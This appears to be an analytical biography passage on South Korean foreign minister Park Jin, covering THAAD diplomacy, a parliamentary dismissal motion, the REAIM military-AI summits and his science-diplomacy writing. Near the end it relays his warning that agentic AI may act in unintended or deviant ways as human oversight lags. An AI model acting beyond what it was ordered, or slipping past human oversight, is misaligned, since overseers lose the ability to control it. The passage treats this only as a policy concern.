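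Each minister stated his government's position on THAAD, and the two agreed that the issue should not become a "stumbling block". *Chinese and ROK Foreign Ministers Have In-depth Exchange of Views on THAAD* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022) adds that the two sides should take each other's security concerns seriously. Seoul could accept that wording without moving any launchers, and Beijing could cite it in later complaints. Neither side conceded anything, but they found a way to keep talking, and Park probably could not have got more.

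He also proposed a joint action plan for relations between the two countries, but it made little progress. According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two ministers agreed in a later exchange to "accelerate the consultations" on the plan, alongside talks on supply chains, direct flights and extending their free trade agreement to services and investment.

In October 2023 Park argued to Choi that closer ties with the United States and Japan need not lead to friction with China. He pointed to "a steady flow of high-level talks". In September Yoon had met the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, in Jakarta, and South Korea's prime minister had met President Xi Jinping in Hangzhou. Xi said he would seriously consider visiting South Korea for the first time since 2014.

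But earlier that year China's ambassador had publicly warned South Koreans against betting on China to lose to the United States. Pacific Forum lists three occasions in 2022 when Chinese state media attacked South Korea for working with the United States and its partners. Seoul hoped to host a summit with China and Japan before the end of 2023, but the summit did not take place until May 2024, after Park had left. Xi's visit came in the autumn of 2025, under a different South Korean president.

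Park was right that Beijing would keep talking, and the open break that critics feared did not happen. But he also claimed that South Korea could move closer to Washington and Tokyo without hurting its relations with Beijing. The delays suggest that the move did hurt them, though modestly.

### The dismissal motion

On 29 September 2022, four and a half months after Park became minister, the Assembly voted to ask Yoon to dismiss him over Yoon's week-long trip to Britain, the United States and Canada. In New York, a microphone had picked up Yoon swearing, apparently about legislators, as he left an event with Biden. The Democratic Party called the whole trip an "unprecedented diplomatic disaster", as Kim Arin reported in *'Diplomatic disaster': Democratic Party calls to sack foreign minister* (2022), and held Park responsible.

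Park had not said anything into the microphone. But the constitution lets the Assembly recommend the removal of the prime minister or a cabinet minister, not the president or his personal staff, so anyone who wanted to use this power to punish the government for the trip had to target the foreign minister. Korea Pro's *Voting no confidence in the foreign minister hardly helps ROK diplomacy* (2022) called him the "fall guy".

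The motion passed by 168 votes to 1, with one blank ballot, according to The Independent. It needed a majority of all members, and the Democrats had enough seats, 169, to pass it alone. The governing party's members boycotted the vote and protested outside the chamber.

The Assembly can only recommend a dismissal, and the president decides whether to act on it. By custom, however, a minister resigned once such a motion passed. This was the seventh to pass in South Korea's history, and nearly all the ministers named in the earlier ones had resigned. The exception came in 2016, when President Park Geun-hye became the first president to refuse the recommendation and kept her agriculture minister. Opposition members then declined to deal with him as a minister.

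Yoon followed her example. The day after the vote, his press secretary, Kim Eun-hye, told reporters in a text message that the president "does not accept the recommendation", as Nam reported. Park could still have resigned, as most of the earlier ministers had. He said on the night of the vote that he would carry on "without wavering", and the next morning he defended the results of the trip to reporters. He argued that it was a time to think about the national interest and not political strife, now using the principle he had stated on his nomination to defend his own job.

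The Assembly's annual inspection of the foreign ministry stalled on 4 October because Park had stayed in office and Democratic members wanted him out of the room, according to Daum's *Parliamentary inspection crippled as opposition demands foreign minister exit*. Korea Pro warned that a prolonged boycott could hamper the government if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The North held no such test while Park was minister, and he stayed in the post for another fifteen months.

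### Replacement by Cho Tae-yul

Yoon named Cho Tae-yul as the next foreign minister on 19 December 2023, during a wider cabinet reshuffle and with a general election due in April. Asia News Network's *Eyeing economic security, President Yoon names NIS, foreign minister picks* reported that Park had just told the broadcaster YTN he would "return to the National Assembly" and help his party win over the public if a reshuffle came. He still held his seat, so he meant that he wanted to run for another term. CSIS's *Impact Player*, a profile of Cho, also links the change to Park's election plans.

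The presidential office explained its choice of Cho rather than its decision to replace Park. Cho was a career diplomat who had been ambassador to the United Nations and had spent years on trade negotiations. Yoon's chief of staff, Kim Dae-ki, said this experience would help at a time when economic and security questions were closely connected.

Yoon appointed Cho on 10 January 2024, a day after the Assembly adopted the report of his confirmation hearing. In *Inauguration Speech by H.E. Cho Tae-yul Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2024), Cho thanked Park for "completing the framework" of Yoon's plan to make South Korea a "global pivotal state", one with a larger role in world affairs. New ministers usually praise their predecessors, but "framework" suited a strategy whose critics had asked for more detail. Park left to campaign in Seodaemun B, where he lost the April election.

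## Military AI and science diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

On 16 February 2023, Foreign Minister Park gave one of the closing speeches at the first international summit on military AI, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the two-day summit in The Hague.

Until then diplomats had mostly discussed military AI in a group of experts attached to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. That group deals only with lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human decisions, but armed forces also use AI for work such as logistics and intelligence. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. It agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019 but came no closer to a ban, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The hosts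 of a separate summit could widen the subject, and a government that disliked the result could refuse to sign it but not block it.

*Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (DutchNews, 2023) traces the idea to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. South Korea became involved through an accord that President Yoon and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, signed in Seoul in November 2022, according to *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* (Kang, 2023). The Dutch ambassador in Seoul said the summit showed how "smaller and medium-sized countries" could start an international discussion. That suited Yoon, who wanted South Korea to play a larger role in the world. The Dutch gained a partner outside Europe and NATO that could help bring in other governments.

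### The Call to Action

About 2,000 people attended, and representatives of 80 states met in a closed session on the second day. The result was the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), a statement of 25 points. In most of the points, the endorsers only recognise or stress something. They invite states to do three fairly modest things: keep discussing military AI with companies, researchers and civil society; learn more about it through research, training and sharing good practices; and write national strategies and principles for using it.

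The endorsers also said they would work to keep humans "responsible and accountable" for decisions made with military AI. They wanted human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This is a large exception, because armed forces often want AI when people have too little time to decide. The Call to Action does not prohibit any weapon or set any deadline.

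Reports differ on how many countries endorsed it. In his speech at the REAIM Summit closing event, Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra (2023) said more than 60 had, and several news reports gave 60. But the official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023), filed under the date of the speech, has 57 names, including Palestine. Just Security also counted 57 the following month. The best figure is therefore 57, as of February or March 2023, since the list itself is undated and the Dutch may have revised it after the summit. Hoekstra was probably rounding up or counting promises.

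### Park's closing speech

In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*, Park (2023) said AI made him think of *The Terminator*, in which people try to stop the rise of a dangerous AI system called Skynet. He took the film as a warning about unintended consequences. He said governments had to act "before it is too late" and gave two reasons why controlling AI would be harder than controlling earlier weapons.

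One difficulty Park raised was that AI is mainly "invisible software, not visible hardware". He did not elaborate. Satellites can photograph missile launchers and inspectors can count them, but nobody can count the copies of a program this way, and an update can change what a drone does without changing how it looks. Civilian uses add to the difficulty. Courthouse News gave the example of a Japanese system for sorting pastries that developers adapted within a few years to identify cancer cells.

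This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty on military AI could work like a treaty on missiles. But it also weakens the case for a voluntary statement, since outsiders cannot easily check whether the endorsers are keeping their word.

Park's other reason was the tension between countries that have AI and those that do not. Because AI matters so much to daily life and the economy, he expected "natural reservations" about any control that stopped latecomers from developing their own AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced a similar complaint for decades, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons but bars the rest from having them.

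The summit only partly supported Park's view. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the Call to Action. Just Security lists South Africa and the Latin American states among those seeking a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so some of the countries that did not endorse it probably wanted stricter limits. Park had not mentioned resistance from the countries that were ahead, but the United States and other powerful countries were reluctant to accept legal limits for fear of falling behind their rivals, according to *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023).

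He said the matter was especially important for South Korea because of North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, but did not explain the connection. He may have meant that the North could add AI to its weapons, or that a faulty system could turn a false alarm into a war. But a threatened country also has more reason to want military AI for itself, so the North's programmes do not make restraint any easier for Seoul.

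Park ended by calling the responsible military use of AI "not just a technical matter, but a political one". He offered to bring governments, companies, researchers and civil society together, and to put the subject on the agenda of a security forum that South Korea hosts each year. He encouraged other countries to support the Call to Action and welcomed a separate American declaration, whose 12 guidelines were more specific. He also announced that South Korea would host the second REAIM summit.

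He did not propose a ban, a binding treaty or any form of inspection. He also did not say which military uses of AI he meant when he spoke of preventing "wrong uses".

Critics saw the same weakness in the whole summit. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, asked, "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" According to Sterling, she objected that states could develop military AI however they liked, as long as they could call it responsible. Human Rights Watch, responding to the American declaration, wanted governments to start negotiating binding law.

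Hoekstra answered that the conference was "only the starting point of a long process" and that AI was more about managing risk than about traditional arms control. The Dutch government also told parliament, in a letter published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2023), that a broad dialogue was essential to eventually reaching effective international regulation.

These answers are somewhat at odds. Better testing and training may be enough to manage risk, and states can start on both without a treaty, but if the aim is regulation, the summits have to lead to some. The organisers reasonably argued that demanding binding rules in 2023 would have driven away some of the countries whose armed forces matter most. But this only justifies a weak first statement, and critics could reasonably ask what came after it.

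### Seoul and A Coruña

| Summit | Outcome | States attending | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 90 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | No | No |

South Korea held the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) on 9 and 10 September 2024, as Park had promised, eight months after he left the ministry. His successor, Cho Tae-yul, chaired the ministers' meeting. According to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), 61 states supported the Blueprint for Action, which sets out principles on international law, human responsibility, reliable systems and appropriate human involvement. China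 did not support it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the first summit had been about "shared understanding" and that "now we are getting more towards action", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

Support then fell sharply. Only 35 countries endorsed the Pathways to Action at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, counted 40 endorsements by 26 February. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had grown to 45 names by July, well short of the Seoul total.

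Delegates gave two explanations in a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were also uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attribute the fall mainly to the first cause. This seems right, because the Blueprint was already more concrete than the Call to Action and had gained endorsements, although it lost China's.

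None of the three summits has produced a binding rule. A commission the Dutch set up after the first summit recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, the states at A Coruña left this out. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, so states can still discuss the subject there if there is no fourth summit, which nobody had offered to host as of February 2026.

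Park played a limited part. The Dutch began the process, Yoon and Rutte agreed to cooperate, and Cho ran the Seoul summit. Park's clearest contribution was to publicly announce a second summit, which made it awkward for his government to back out.

### Teaching science diplomacy

After losing his seat in April 2024, Park returned to university teaching, joining KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, that autumn, according to KAIST di-Lab's *Former Minister Jin Park's visit*. He is now a distinguished invited professor at its graduate school of science and technology policy, where he teaches a course called "Science Diplomacy". He trained in law and politics but had served on the National Assembly's science and technology committee, according to St Antony's College.

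He is also a senior adviser at Kim & Chang, South Korea's largest law firm. Large South Korean firms often recruit former ministers and senior officials as advisers. His fellowship at St Antony's is honorary.

Science diplomacy includes using scientific advice in foreign policy, using diplomacy to help researchers work across borders, and using joint research to improve relations with other countries. Park's recent lectures have mostly been about the last two. At the University of the Philippines he suggested joint vaccine research, AI in education, renewable energy and student exchanges, according to Concordia's *Former ROK foreign minister speaks on science diplomacy, Philippine-Korea relations*. In June 2026 he was due to speak at Cambridge on how science diplomacy could help relations between South Korea and Britain, according to the University of Cambridge's *Science Diplomacy* (2026).

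KAIST opened a Center for Science Diplomacy in May 2026, with Park as chair of its advisory committee. KAIST's *Launch of Center for Science Diplomacy* lists him as the keynote speaker at the opening forum on 13 May, to which the university invited ambassadors and other diplomats. On 1 July he led a delegation to a university in Tokyo, where the two sides discussed working together, according to Science Tokyo's *Distinguished Invited Professor Dr. Jin Park* (2026).

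### The September 2026 article

In *Korea's science diplomacy in the age of technopolitics*, published in The Korea Times on 8 September 2026, Park (2026) argued that technology now matters about as much to a country's power as territory, resources and armed force. The term "technopolitics" comes from the historian Gabrielle Hecht, who used it for how political aims shaped the design of nuclear technology. Park uses it more broadly for states' use of technology as a policy tool. He thinks South Korea should respond with a lasting strategy instead of "a series of one-off events", and he counts the Seoul REAIM summit among the country's achievements so far.

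In a one-paragraph warning about AI, Park writes that the risk of "unintended or potentially deviant behavior" grows as "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, becomes more capable. He says "recent cases" have demonstrated this risk but does not name any. He adds that safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks will matter more if human control and oversight fall behind AI's capabilities.

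The warning is reasonable, but the remedy covers only part of it. Defences against hacking help when a person orders a cyberattack from an AI system that works as its makers intended. They help only sometimes when an AI agent does something that nobody ordered, which need not be an attack. Park says that states must cooperate to control AI but does not say what they should agree on.

On China, he recommends managing the risks around security-sensitive technologies while "maintaining channels" on climate change, public health and AI safety. He argues generally that scientific cooperation can build trust between countries with political differences, and makes no separate argument for the AI channel. He took a similar approach in Qingdao in 2022, when he tried to keep Beijing talking. His case may be stronger now, because China has not endorsed a REAIM document since the first. The main difficulty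 will be deciding what counts as safety. Two governments can usefully compare ways of testing an AI system for dangerous abilities, but the results may also reveal its military or intelligence uses.

The article ends with three proposals for new institutions:

1. a national science diplomacy strategy, with a central body to coordinate it across the government;
2. more science and technology officers at South Korean embassies, which would gather information on technology and support international research;
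3. a permanent platform for scientists, businesses, universities, policymakers and diplomats, modelled on the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator in Switzerland.

The second proposal is the most practical. A foreign ministry that wants to negotiate about AI needs people who understand it, and a government can hire them without anyone else's agreement. The first depends on how much power the new body would have over ministries with their own budgets, which Park does not discuss. The third is close to what KAIST wants its own center to become. Park chairs that center's advisory committee, so he has an interest in the proposal, though that does not make it a bad idea. The note under his article mentions his professorship but not his role on the committee. All three proposals would prepare South Korea to take part in talks on the oversight of AI agents, but they would do little directly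 about the oversight itself.

Park's view of the danger has shifted since The Hague. In his 2023 speech there, he illustrated it with a film and spoke mostly about what armed forces might do with AI. In the 2026 article, he points to real events without naming them and worries more about how the systems themselves behave. The speech presented the matter as urgent because of North Korea, which the article does not mention.

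In the speech, Park only predicted that latecomers would resist controls, but in the article he offers a partial answer. He wants South Korea to train people in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, help build data centers there and define research problems jointly with local universities and companies. Countries that have some AI of their own may be more willing to discuss limits on it, although they will also have more to lose from them. His position on the limits themselves has changed very little. He writes of helping to shape solutions "where common rules are required", but he still does not say what the rules should be or whether they should be binding.
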